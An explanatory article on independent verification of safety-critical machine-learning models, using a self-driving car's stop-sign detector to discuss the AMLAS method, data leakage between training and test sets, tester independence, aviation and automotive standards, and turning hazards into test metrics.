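# Independent verification of machine-learning models before deployment: testing performance limits and proving formal properties

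## What verification checks in a machine-learning model

Verifying a machine-learning model means checking, before deployment, that the finished model meets its stated requirements. The practice comes from safety engineering, where faults can kill and people other than the builders also check the work. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Verifiers can test the model on data its developers never had. For some models and requirements, they can also prove mathematically that the model behaves as required for every input in a given set.

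Verification is most mature for models trained once on labelled data and then left unchanged. The most fully developed method for these models is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York.

### A stop-sign detector

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a road-sign detector in a self-driving car to explain AMLAS. The detector receives frames from a video camera after they have been processed to even out the light, remove sensor noise and resize the picture. In each frame, it draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around every object it finds, then gives each box a label, such as "car" or "stop sign". The boxes and labels go into a database of nearby objects, which also takes in information from other sensors. A decision component uses the database to control the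 brakes, accelerator and steering.

If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. One missed frame rarely matters, because the camera records many frames of each sign and the decision component has several chances to register it. The danger arises when too few frames show a detection while the car still has room to brake. The detector may also label a tree or an advertising board as a stop sign. The car then brakes for no reason that the driver behind can see, which risks a rear-end collision or a sudden overtaking manoeuvre. Detecting a real sign but getting its position wrong can be as dangerous. On a motorway, a car might stop on the main carriageway for a sign that applies only to traffic leaving at the exit. The detector can also give a real sign the wrong label, such as reporting a stop sign as a give-way sign.

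Whether any of these errors hurts someone depends on the rest of the car and on the road, so nobody can tell how good the detector has to be by examining the detector alone.

### How training produces the model

The detector is a product of supervised learning. People collect images and mark each one, mostly by hand, with the correct boxes and labels. Call an image *x* and its correct answer *y*. The training set is then a list of *n* pairs:

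$$T = (x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$$

Developers assume that some unknown function *f* links each image *x* to the correct answer, *y = f(x)*. Training is a search for a function *h* that approximates *f*. In a neural network, *h* has a fixed layout and a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A loss function measures how far the answers *h(x)* are from the correct answers across the training set, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss.

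The model has to generalise, that is, to give good answers on images outside the training set. A single high-definition frame holds 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, more than six million numbers, and no collection of photographs comes near to covering the possible combinations. A model with a low loss on the training set may still fail to generalise. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that adds simulated scenes to its real recordings because hazardous situations are hard to film. The resulting model can have an overly complex boundary between "safe" and "hazardous" that follows sensor noise and the simulator's visual artefacts. Such a model scores well on the development data and badly elsewhere, which developers call overfitting.

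### Data in place of a specification

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers break a broad requirement into narrower ones until each is precise enough to program. A reviewer can then trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this does not work for neural networks, because a network's code is not comparable to classical code and the requirements for tasks that need networks typically cannot be made concrete enough to count as low-level requirements.

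The stop-sign detector has both problems. Its code consists largely of generic arithmetic, which would look much the same in a program that finds tumours. What makes it a detector of signs is the values of its parameters, and no single parameter answers to a requirement that anyone could state. At the other end, no engineer can write down in pixels what a stop sign looks like at dusk behind a branch. (If one could, there would be little reason to use machine learning at all.)

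Data fill much of the gap. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) treat the data as an encoding of the requirements that developers want the model to embody. This saves developers from writing out every requirement, but requirements can be left out unnoticed. If a training set has no snowy roads, the specification it encodes omits snow, and no reviewer will find the omission by reading the code. Hawkins and colleagues consider rare events the greatest problem. Safety incidents are rare, so the data hardly cover them, yet these are the cases for which developers need concrete requirements.

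Verifiers therefore work from a fairly short list of explicit safety requirements. In the running example, one requirement is that the detector must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. This requirement constrains the detector's behaviour but not how the detector achieves it, so verifiers have to check behaviour.

The missing specification also makes repair harder. When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer can look for the faulty line, but Hawkins and colleagues note that it is difficult to see what change would fix a learnt model. A team that finds too many errors in bright sunlight will usually collect more sunlit images and retrain the model without knowing whether this will fix the problem.

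### Validation, internal testing and monitoring

Validation checks that the requirements and the resulting system suit the intended use. A detector might pass verification against the 80-metre requirement and still be unsafe because 80 metres is too short for that car on a wet road. AMLAS includes a separate activity for catching such mistakes, in which domain experts review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and observe how it behaves in a range of driving situations.

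Machine-learning developers use the term "validation" differently. Ashmore and colleagues explain that "model validation" is the frequent evaluation of a model during training, which the development team itself carries out to adjust the training algorithm. It has nothing to do with users' needs. Even careful documents can confuse "verification" and "validation". *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report on neural networks in aviation by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), labels the same step "learning process verification" in a diagram and "learning process validation" in the text.

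Developers also test their own models, as they should. Training involves chance, so repeated runs give different models, and a team may end up with many that all appear to meet the requirements. Internal tests help the team choose among them, for instance by weighing missed signs against false detections. But the best score among many candidates is partly due to luck, which is one reason the team's internal score can't establish that the chosen model meets the requirements.

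Monitoring begins once the model is in service. Paterson and colleagues divide it into two kinds. Online monitoring compares the model's performance in actual use with its requirements, so that the system can switch to another component or mode when performance drops. Offline monitoring tracks wider changes that might make the requirements themselves unsuitable. They mention an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, whose deployment revealed hazardous conditions that nobody had identified during design. In one, the system correctly classified the tissue as positive but marked too little of it on the tissue map. Verification against the original requirements could hardly have caught this, because the hazard analysis behind them did not include it.

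### Three data sets and who holds them

AMLAS divides the data by purpose and by holder. The developers hold the *development data*, with which they train and tune the model. They also hold the *internal test data*, which they keep out of training and use to compare their candidates. Independent testers hold the *verification data*. The model meets these only after the developers have declared it fit for release, and the developers never see them. (Ashmore and colleagues, two years earlier, had described only a training set and a verification set, with part of the training set held back for tuning.)

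Verification data differ from development data in what they contain as well as in who holds them. Development data should be balanced, with enough examples of every kind of sign, and complete, with every relevant condition present, but verification data need not be either. The testers collect verification data to break the model, so the set over-represents difficult but realistic cases. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a rainy, icy, foggy road on which an approaching vehicle is on the wrong side. A self-driving car might meet this, but a data set that reflects normal driving is unlikely to include it. The raw error rate on verification data therefore does not estimate the error rate in ordinary driving.

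Verifiers do not tell developers which images the model failed on, because developers could add those images to the training set. The model would then pass the test but still have the same weakness on every similar image. The required separation between the two teams, in data, staff or organisation, depends on how critical the model is.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS builds on the 2019 survey by Ashmore and colleagues, which divided the lifecycle of a machine-learning model into four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. The York group added two stages before these, published the result as guidance in February 2021, and described it again in a peer-reviewed journal article in 2025.

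In stage 1, engineers take the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and assign the relevant ones to the detector, still without mentioning machine learning. In stage 2, they translate these into requirements on the model's performance and robustness, which is the degree to which it keeps meeting its requirements when something disturbs the input. Stage 3 produces the three data sets and a justification of their contents. In stage 4, the developers train candidate models, test them internally and select one. Stage 5 is verification. In stage 6, engineers install the model on its intended hardware and test it again, because installation can change it. For example, a car's on-board computer may need a version of the network with less precise parameters, and the team then has to rerun the verification on that computer. Each stage also contributes part of the assurance argument, the structured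 case that links the safety claim to its evidence, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

Teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis, to automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and to a wildfire alert system. This is decent evidence that people can follow the method, but not yet that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that their article rests on an illustrative example and that further case studies are still under way. They mainly consider traditional models and set aside generative ones, such as large language models.

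Aviation arrived at a similar structure independently. Engineers traditionally follow a V-shaped process, in which the left arm runs down from requirements to implementation and the right arm runs back up through the matching checks. In a project that ran from July 2019 to March 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight-control software, adapted this process into a W for machine learning. As Cima and colleagues describe it, the first descent goes from requirements through data management and preparation for learning to training. The middle peak is an evaluation of the trained model on a test set. The second descent moves the model onto the aircraft's own hardware and software, and the last ascent repeats the checks there, ending with an independent review of whether the team used the data correctly throughout.

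EASA presented the W-shaped cycle as key to certifying machine learning in safety-critical uses. Formal rules have developed more slowly. In August 2025, EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, released for comment a draft process standard for aeronautical products that contain AI (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). EASA followed in November with proposed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

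### Inside stage 5

The verifiers start with the safety requirements from stage 2, the verification data from stage 3 and the single model the developers selected in stage 4. The model is finished at this point, and the verifiers do not adjust it.

AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, which may be a test or a formal proof. Verifiers can combine the two, and they must justify their choice. Testing alone is enough to cover any requirement.

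In test-based verification, the testers run the model on the verification data and score its answers using the measures specified in the requirements. They pay particular attention to cases on the boundary of what the model should handle. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add images showing the extremes of the expected conditions, and combinations of conditions that trouble human drivers or earlier autonomous vehicles, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. When no photograph of such a scene exists, they create one by altering an existing photograph.

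Testing can find failures without showing how far they extend. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance. Testers try it at evenly spaced values of temperature, humidity and precipitation, and it operates safely at all but three isolated points. Because neural networks are non-linear, the testers cannot tell from safe results at neighbouring points how large the unsafe region around each failure is, so they have to gather more data there.

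Formal verification closes gaps of this kind when it works. The verifiers restate a requirement as a formal property, a mathematical statement about the model's outputs for every input in a defined set, and then calculate whether it holds. They get a proof if they succeed and typically a counterexample if they fail, which is a specific input on which the model violates the property and which the developers can use in the next round of work. Hawkins and colleagues cite a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, which gives unmanned aircraft steering advice to prevent collisions. Researchers used solvers for logical and arithmetic constraints to verify that the regions in which it raises an alert are uniform and contain no inconsistent alerts.

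Verification is much harder for camera images. Paterson and colleagues say the techniques do not yet scale to networks as large as many of those used in industry. The techniques have been useful for guaranteeing that small changes to one given input do not change the model's answer, but this is much weaker than a guarantee that a detector will recognize stop signs in the rain. For a detector like the one in the example, most of the evidence will come from tests.

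The stage produces a set of results and a log. The results cover each requirement, in terms that a safety engineer can relate to driving on the road, and include the conditions and combinations of conditions tested. The log records how the verifiers obtained the results: which tests they ran, within what bounds and why, which formal techniques they used, how they translated ordinary language into formal properties, and what they did to keep the verification data away from the developers. An outsider would struggle to interpret the results without the log. For example, finding 96% of the signs is a good result for a detector only if its developers never had the images.

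The verifiers then include the results and the log in the assurance argument. Besides claiming that the model passed, they must claim that the test platform adequately represents the one in the car. For any proof, they must also claim that the proof's mathematical model adequately represents the real network and its surroundings. The 2021 guidance requires evidence that both representations are adequate, but explicitly leaves open how to develop that evidence.

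## Keeping the testers and their data independent of the developers

A stop-sign detector's test score is worth little if the test images influenced how its developers built it. Projects usually guard against this by keeping the test data separate, but they can also separate the people, their employers, their tools and the test's funding. Each separation removes a different error, and a project may have one without the others. For instance, a tester may work for another company but still use the developers' images.

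Testers need separate data because a large network can store a good deal about individual training images, so its score on those images partly measures memorization. Testing on new images removes that error but doesn't reveal gaps that the training and test data share. Suppose the developers and testers of a traffic-sign detector buy recordings from the same fleet, which drove only between April and October. Even if the two sets have no images in common, neither shows a sign covered in snow, so the detector can pass without anyone learning how it performs in winter.

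A similar problem arises when developers and testers use the same labelling firm. If its staff skip half-hidden signs, the test counts the detector as right when it skips them too. A gap shared through a simulator can be harder to notice because the scenes look varied. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often neglect sensor noise, such as the reflections a laser scanner picks up. A model trained and tested in one such simulator gets unnaturally clean signals both times.

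AMLAS does not entirely close this gap because it checks all three data sets against the same requirements, so a condition missing from those requirements can be missing from every set. Telling the testers to try to break the model partly makes up for this, since they may find conditions that nobody listed.

A tester who did not develop the model can catch the developer's misreading of a requirement. For example, a developer may take "correctly detect" to mean that the detector's box touches the sign, and write a test that accepts any overlap. A separate tester might expect the box to cover most of the sign, and the two can settle the question before the car is on the road. If the requirement itself is wrong, however, both will test for the wrong thing.

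A tester who didn't develop the model is still under pressure to pass it if they report to the manager in charge of the launch date. Moving the testers to another department or company relieves that pressure, but it does not improve their data or their understanding of the model.

The need for independent tools is easy to overlook. For example, if the developers' scoring program leaves out every frame in which the detector drew no box, it doesn't count the signs missed in those frames, and an outside team that uses the program will get the same inflated result. A second program written by other people would probably expose the fault, although both programs may still depend on the same underlying library and share any errors in it.

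A testing firm that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, whatever its legal status. Payment from another source removes that reason but doesn't make the firm better at testing.

Machine-learning competitions come close to having all these separations. According to *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), impartial third parties with the expertise and incentive to avoid errors create the data and evaluate the models. No contestant has access to the held-out data before the end. In most scientific research that uses machine learning, the model's developers have the entire data set, and this is often how leakage occurs.

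### How test data leak into a model

Data leakage occurs when information about the test data influences how the model is built. It usually happens without dishonesty. In the simplest case, a photograph stored in two folders ends up in both the training set and the test set. A program that compares files will find such duplicates.

Keeping test data independent is harder with video. A camera that records 30 frames a second while a car approaches a sign for four seconds produces 120 pictures of one sign. Suppose a developer pools the frames from all the cars and randomly assigns 70% to training and 30% to testing. The probability that both of a test frame's immediate neighbours also land in the test set is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. About 91% of the test frames therefore have a nearly identical frame in the training set, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later.

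*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) notes that developers mostly check only that no identical image occurs in both the training and test sets. Near-identical images pass that check, and a model can then score well by memorising backgrounds, as *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) explains for VisDrone, a collection of drone videos that researchers use to compare detectors. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* by Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), an engineer at a carmaker recalled making this mistake by pooling the images from different vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% to 30%.

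Developers can prevent this by assigning each whole recording to one set. But cars return to the same junctions, so the same stop sign can still appear in both the training and test sets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured this geographic overlap in nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 drives through Boston and Singapore, which its makers had divided by time. About 85% of the test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, a collection from six American cities, the figure was 42%.

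The study concerns models that map lane dividers, road edges and crossings from a car's sensor data. When the researchers retrained and retested such models on training and test sets from separate locations, some lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers consider it fair to divide the data by time when the task is detecting other vehicles, because the same vehicle will not be in the same position in both sets. A stop sign, like a road marking, stays in place. A detector could learn that a sign stands beside a certain red-brick shop, and a test on the same streets would not show whether it can find signs in an unfamiliar town. Cityscapes, another driving dataset, assigns each city to a single set, according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023).

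Leaks also arise when developers prepare the images. If they adjust every picture using the average brightness of the whole collection, the test images slightly affect the training images. Generating variants of existing images can cause a more serious leak. A collection may have few photographs of signs at night, for example, so developers use a program to make variants of them. If they divide the data afterwards, variants of the same photograph end up in both the training and test sets. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) describes the same error in tables of data, where a common technique creates artificial rows close to real ones and so inflates the test accuracy. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends splitting the data before any preprocessing and keeping all the data from one device or scenario together.

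Developers can also carry the information themselves. Suppose a developer looks through the detector's misses on the test set, notices many tilted signs and adds tilted signs to the training set. This is sensible engineering, but it turns the test set into development data. Nobody has copied a file, so no search for duplicates will reveal it. (Even a bare score tells developers something, and repeated use gradually wears a test set out.)

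### How common and how serious leakage is

The best-known evidence comes from published science. Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers, from 17 fields, in which researchers had pointed out errors in their own field's use of machine learning. All 22 reported leakage, which affected 294 studies in total. They sorted the leaks into eight types. Four come from failing to separate the training and test data: having no test set, preprocessing all the data together, choosing input variables using all the data, and leaving in duplicates. A fifth is using inputs that give the answer away, such as a patient's blood-pressure medication in a model that predicts high blood pressure. The other three involve test sets that do not suit the claim, because they include data from before the training period, include people who are also in the training set, or are a biased sample.

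The 294 studies are known cases and don't show how common the problem is, because the search started from papers that reported trouble. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the figure as a lower bound, partly because most reviews examined only the text of the studies and ignored the code. Their earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), listed 329 studies, including all 62 from one radiology review. Princeton University's running list, published under the same title, includes only 16 of those 62, but with newer reviews it had reached 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024.

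They also examined the prediction of civil wars in detail. Their search found 124 papers, and they kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and those four were the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled gaps in the training and test data together. Two others misused a data set with its gaps already filled, and the fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome.

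Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and compared the models by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In three papers the complex models no longer outperformed the simpler ones. In the fourth, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. In the 2022 version, Kapoor and Narayanan add that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. An outside tester who receives only a report cannot catch such errors either, and needs the developers' code and data or fresh data from elsewhere.

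Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much different leaks inflate a model's score. Using 2,047 tables, half of them with fewer than about 1,900 rows, Roth compared a correct procedure with one that contained a single deliberate leak. Rescaling the data with statistics from the whole table raised the AUC by 0.005 at most. Choosing among several model configurations by their test scores raised it by 0.040 on average and inflated the result in 92% of the tables. Duplicates inflated scores most for models that easily memorise single cases.

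For tables like these, testers should worry more about who saw which scores than about rescaling. Roth leaves open whether the results apply to images. For driving video, the figures from nuScenes and Argoverse 2 suggest that locations shared between the training and test data deserve at least as much attention.

Engineers' knowledge of leakage seems to depend on their job. Babu and colleagues interviewed ten people at one carmaker. All six who prepared data or built and tested models had encountered leakage in industry, personal or academic projects. The two system designers and two verification engineers could not name an example from their work, and the verification engineers thought mainly about whether the tests covered enough scenarios. Ten people cannot represent an industry, but the result suggests that separating the teams has a drawback, because the engineers who know most about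 leakage are the ones whose work the verifiers are supposed to check.

Any testing team could run the checks these engineers described. Some used a ready-made network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then had a program find images with similar lists. Others grouped images by GPS position. Two treated unreasonably good performance as a warning in itself, and another recommended a fixed evaluation set from entirely different locations.

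### Degrees of independence and the verification log

AMLAS calls for more independence when the model is more critical. In a medical example from Hawkins and colleagues, the development and verification sets may come from a single hospital or from several. For a more critical model, the engineers may also have to belong to different teams or organisations.

A road-sign model that only displays the speed limit to a human driver might need testing only on recordings from streets the developers did not use. A detector that controls the brakes would justify recordings from different cities, a separate collection team and testers outside the developers' line of management. These examples are illustrative, because AMLAS does not specify how much independence each level of criticality requires, so each project has to argue that its own arrangement is enough. This flexibility suits a method meant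 for hospitals as well as cars, but it also lets a developer under pressure argue for very little independence.

However independent the verifiers are, the developers do not see the verification images. Otherwise, they could fix the model's failure on one image of a stop sign behind a branch, and the model could still fail on other partly hidden signs. The verification log records how the verifiers prevented data leakage. The AMLAS assurance argument includes a separate claim that the verifiers worked independently of development, with this record as evidence.

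AMLAS does not prescribe the log's form. For the stop-sign detector, a useful log would give the place and date of every recording, its distance from the nearest development recording, and the names of everyone with access to the files. It would also list each run of a model on the data, since the developers could have learned something from an unrecorded run.

An assessor who reads a verification log should be able to repeat at least some of its checks, such as the search for similar images. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a comparable document for scientists, a "model info sheet" with 21 questions about leakage, and point out that nobody can confirm the answers without the code, the data and the computing environment. False answers may also reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have asked questions.

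### What independence costs

The first drawback of independence is that the testers know less about the detector than its developers do. Developers know which images they struggled to label, which camera produced blurred frames and which weaknesses they never fully fixed. Outside testers have to rediscover all this, and with limited time they may spread their tests over conditions that the detector handles easily. The sensible remedy is for the developers to give the testers their logs, internal test results and a list of suspected weaknesses, while the testers keep their images to themselves.

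Companies may refuse to share their training data and model parameters because these are valuable. A tester who can only submit images and read the answers can still measure how often the detector fails, but cannot attempt a mathematical proof, which requires the parameters, or check for leakage, which requires comparing the training images with the test images. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short code that stays similar when the image changes only slightly. A developer could hand over these codes and keep the images. Comparing the codes would find near-identical frames but could easily miss the same junction seen from another direction, a kind of leak that engineers described to Babu and colleagues.

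Independence also takes time and money. The testers need their own recordings, preferably from other towns, and people to label them. If the model fails, retesting may require new recordings because the developers have learnt something from the result. A company that has promised a launch date will be tempted to shorten the process, and the easiest way is to hold back part of the developers' own recordings and call it verification data.

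The hardest part of keeping testers independent is stopping developers from choosing and paying them, since the developer is usually the one who wants the test. A developer who can pick among several firms can pick a lenient one, even if no firm falsifies results. An authority could instead appoint the tester, fix the fee in advance and receive the results at the same time as the developer. Each of these steps weakens the tester's incentive to please the developer, but an authority that knows little about machine learning may appoint a firm that knows little too.

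When the budget is limited, separate test data are probably the most useful form of independence for a detector of this kind. An in-house team with recordings from other cities is likely to find more faults than an outside firm given a random third of the developers' frames. Organisational separation becomes more valuable later, when somebody has to report a failure that will delay the product.

### Standards and law

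The degrees of independence are most explicit in aviation. Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software that the American body RTCA published in 2011, as a way of complying with their rules. Manufacturers generally follow it, though it is not a law. It gives software a level from A to E based on how severe the consequences of a failure would be. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, 30 of the 71 objectives require independence. At Level D, 2 of 26 do, and Level E has no objectives.

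Independence in DO-178C means that someone other than the developer of an item verifies it, or that a tool does equivalent work. The verifier may work for the same company. Conventional code does not learn from examples, so the standard understandably has no rule about keeping test images from developers. A manufacturer could therefore meet this definition and still test a neural network on frames adjacent to those it was trained on.

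The aviation documents written for machine learning are less binding so far. EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE are jointly developing a process standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The comment period for the draft ended in mid-September 2025. Even when finished, a standard of this kind binds a manufacturer only through an authority that accepts or requires it.

The specifications that EASA proposed in NPA 2025-07 respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They start with the areas of aviation that the Act names and are designed so that they can be extended to others. They have no legal force until EASA adopts a final text. EASA's concept paper of June 2026 is guidance and is not binding either.

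For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification that manufacturers follow voluntarily unless a contract or an authority requires it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes it as industry guidance that adapts two older standards to machine learning: ISO 26262, on faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, on systems that are unsafe even when nothing is broken. It shifts the emphasis from the program to the data and the tools. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) adds that engineers are meant to use it alongside the older two.

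ISO 26262 already grades independence. For its main safety reviews, the reviewer must be a different person, a member of a different team, or someone from a different department or organisation, depending on the risk. These grades concern people and management. Babu and colleagues find that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 offer little guidance on preventing the contamination of data sets, so a carmaker that meets the highest grade still has to work out for itself how to separate its images.

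An independent test may well show that a model meets its safety requirements for only part of its inputs. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers who find this to report it to the people developing the larger system, according to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026). If the stop-sign detector works in daylight but fails in fog, the engineers responsible for the whole car need to know, since they can restrict where it drives.

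The EU AI Act is the only binding law among these texts. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, the provider assesses its own system. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, as do many medical devices under separate medical-device laws.

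The Act's requirements apply to cars and aircraft through the rules of their own sectors, which is why EASA is writing specifications, and a public authority approves the vehicle or aircraft. The manufacturer of the stop-sign detector therefore cannot rely on self-assessment, although a maker of recruitment software can. The Act defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation of the AI system", but where self-assessment applies, the provider may carry out that evaluation itself, using test data it selected.

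## Turning safety requirements into test criteria and formal properties

Independent testers with their own images still need to know what counts as a pass. For the stop-sign detector, they start with a hazard, the car entering a junction at speed, and must translate it into a number they can calculate from the detector's output. If they want a proof, they must also translate it into a formula. A mistake in either translation can let an unsafe model pass every check.

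### From the hazard to a pass mark

Paterson and colleagues start with an acceptable number of missed stop signs, which engineers might set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing the acceptable misses per 1,000 miles by the number of stop signs the car meets in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. For example, if one miss in 100,000 miles is acceptable and the car meets 50 stop signs every 1,000 miles, it can miss one sign in 5,000.

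The camera records many frames of each sign, so the engineers then work out how many detections the decision component needs and how far from the sign it needs them. This depends on the frame rate, the car's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If the detector first reports the sign at 80 metres, the decision component has 30 metres, or 1.5 seconds, in which to register it. At 30 frames a second, that is 45 frames. (These figures are also illustrative.)

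Paterson and colleagues arrive at three safety requirements for the detector:

- SR1: it correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability that it reports a stop sign where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Testers could read SR1 in two ways. If they pool the frames from all signs, a detector that misses one sign in twenty completely and sees the rest perfectly scores about 95% and passes. If the 95% applies to each sign separately, that detector fails. At a steady 20 metres per second, the car covers the 80 metres in four seconds and records 120 frames, so the detector can miss six and still pass. Six misses in a row would last only 0.2 seconds, or four metres of road. The words "any stop sign" suggest the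 stricter reading, but the testers should get written confirmation.

SR2 is less strict than it seems, because at 30 frames a second a 1% error rate allows a false detection about every three seconds. That is tolerable only if the decision component ignores isolated detections. If it braked after three in a row, and errors in successive frames were independent, the car would brake unnecessarily about once in nine hours. The actual rate would likely be higher, because an advertising board that resembles a stop sign in one frame will probably resemble one in the next. A limit on runs of false detections would address the hazard more directly.

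### Precision, recall and average precision

Testers sort a detector's answers into true positives (TP), which match a real sign, false positives (FP), which match nothing, and false negatives (FN), which are signs it missed. The two basic measures are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. SR1 is essentially a limit on recall. Both measures count all errors of the same kind equally, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph.

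Testers use intersection over union (IoU) to decide whether a predicted box matches a sign. IoU is the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. The result depends on how people drew the labels. In the York example, the labelled box must contain the whole sign even if something hides part of it. A detector that boxes only the visible half of a sign therefore gets an IoU of 0.5, and whether that counts as finding the sign depends on the testers' threshold.

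Detectors also attach a confidence score to each box. Lowering the cut-off finds more signs but usually lets in more false detections, so each cut-off gives a different pair of precision and recall. Average precision summarises them all as the area under the curve of precision *p* against recall *r*:

$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\, dr$$

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over the object classes, and often over several IoU thresholds. Paterson and colleagues' first machine-learning requirement, MLR1, is an mAP of at least 0.90 for detecting a stop sign.

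A model can meet a threshold on a single measure and still breach the safety requirements behind that threshold. A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false detections, but misses the rest at every cut-off, has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes MLR1 and fails SR1. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on one measure tends to produce systems that meet the acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. Paterson and colleagues therefore require a justification that the chosen threshold satisfies all three safety requirements. Even with that justification, testers would be wise to report recall and false detections alongside the mAP.

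SR3 is particularly hard to translate because it sets a limit in metres, whereas IoU is a ratio of areas. Paterson and colleagues propose calculating distances from the development videos and showing that boxes with an IoU too low for MLR1 also violate SR3. For safety, it matters more that every box that violates SR3 fails the IoU test. Simple geometry suggests that this holds only for sideways errors. If a sign is 75 centimetres wide, a box of the same width placed 1.2 metres to one side does not touch it, and the IoU is zero. But a sign 81.2 metres away looks only 1.5% smaller than the same sign at 80 metres. Boxes for the two distances can therefore have an IoU of about 0.97, so testers have to check depth in some other way.

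### How an average hides a failing condition

The following invented results come from 10,000 frames, each with one stop sign.

| Condition | Frames | Signs found | Recall | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,000 | 7,840 | 98.0% | 80 | 99.0% |
| Rain | 1,500 | 1,440 | 96.0% | 30 | 98.0% |
| Fog | 500 | 300 | 60.0% | 5 | 98.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,580 | 95.8% | 115 | 98.8% |

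The detector meets a 95% limit on recall overall, yet it misses 40% of the signs in fog. This failure does not show up in precision, because a detector that reports few signs in fog also produces few false detections there. The overall score also depends on the mix of conditions: if the testers replaced 500 of the clear frames with foggy ones, the same detector would score 93.9% and fail. Since verification data deliberately over-represent difficult cases, an overall pass mark is almost meaningless unless someone fixes the mix in advance. It is better to apply the limit to each condition separately.

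Paterson and colleagues do this in MLR2, which requires the detector to meet MLR1 across a stated range of conditions. They divide the operating domain into factors, and each factor into levels. The levels for both rain and fog are none, low, medium and high. Glare is absent or comes from an angle of 0, 30 or 60. Ambient light is normal, bright or dark. None, 10% or 50% of the sign is hidden, and the sign has no damage, minor damage or severe damage.

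That makes 21 levels but 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, some of them impossible. A detector may handle each level separately but fail on a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk, so MLR2 needs to specify which combinations it covers. The York example sets a demanding standard by requiring data for every viable combination. The levels also need measurable definitions, because two teams that disagree about whether 10 millimetres of rain an hour is "medium" or "high" can reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

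The list covers the scene but not the camera. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) start from an existing catalogue of thirty things that degrade a car's camera, such as scratches, misalignment and ageing electronics. They sort the relevant ones into five groups, give each a few states, and remove combinations that make no sense, which leaves 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations in the groups. Each situation becomes part of a requirement, such as "identify pedestrians near the crossing from 50 metres away under these conditions". This ties the performance limit to its conditions, whereas AMLAS lists performance and robustness requirements separately.

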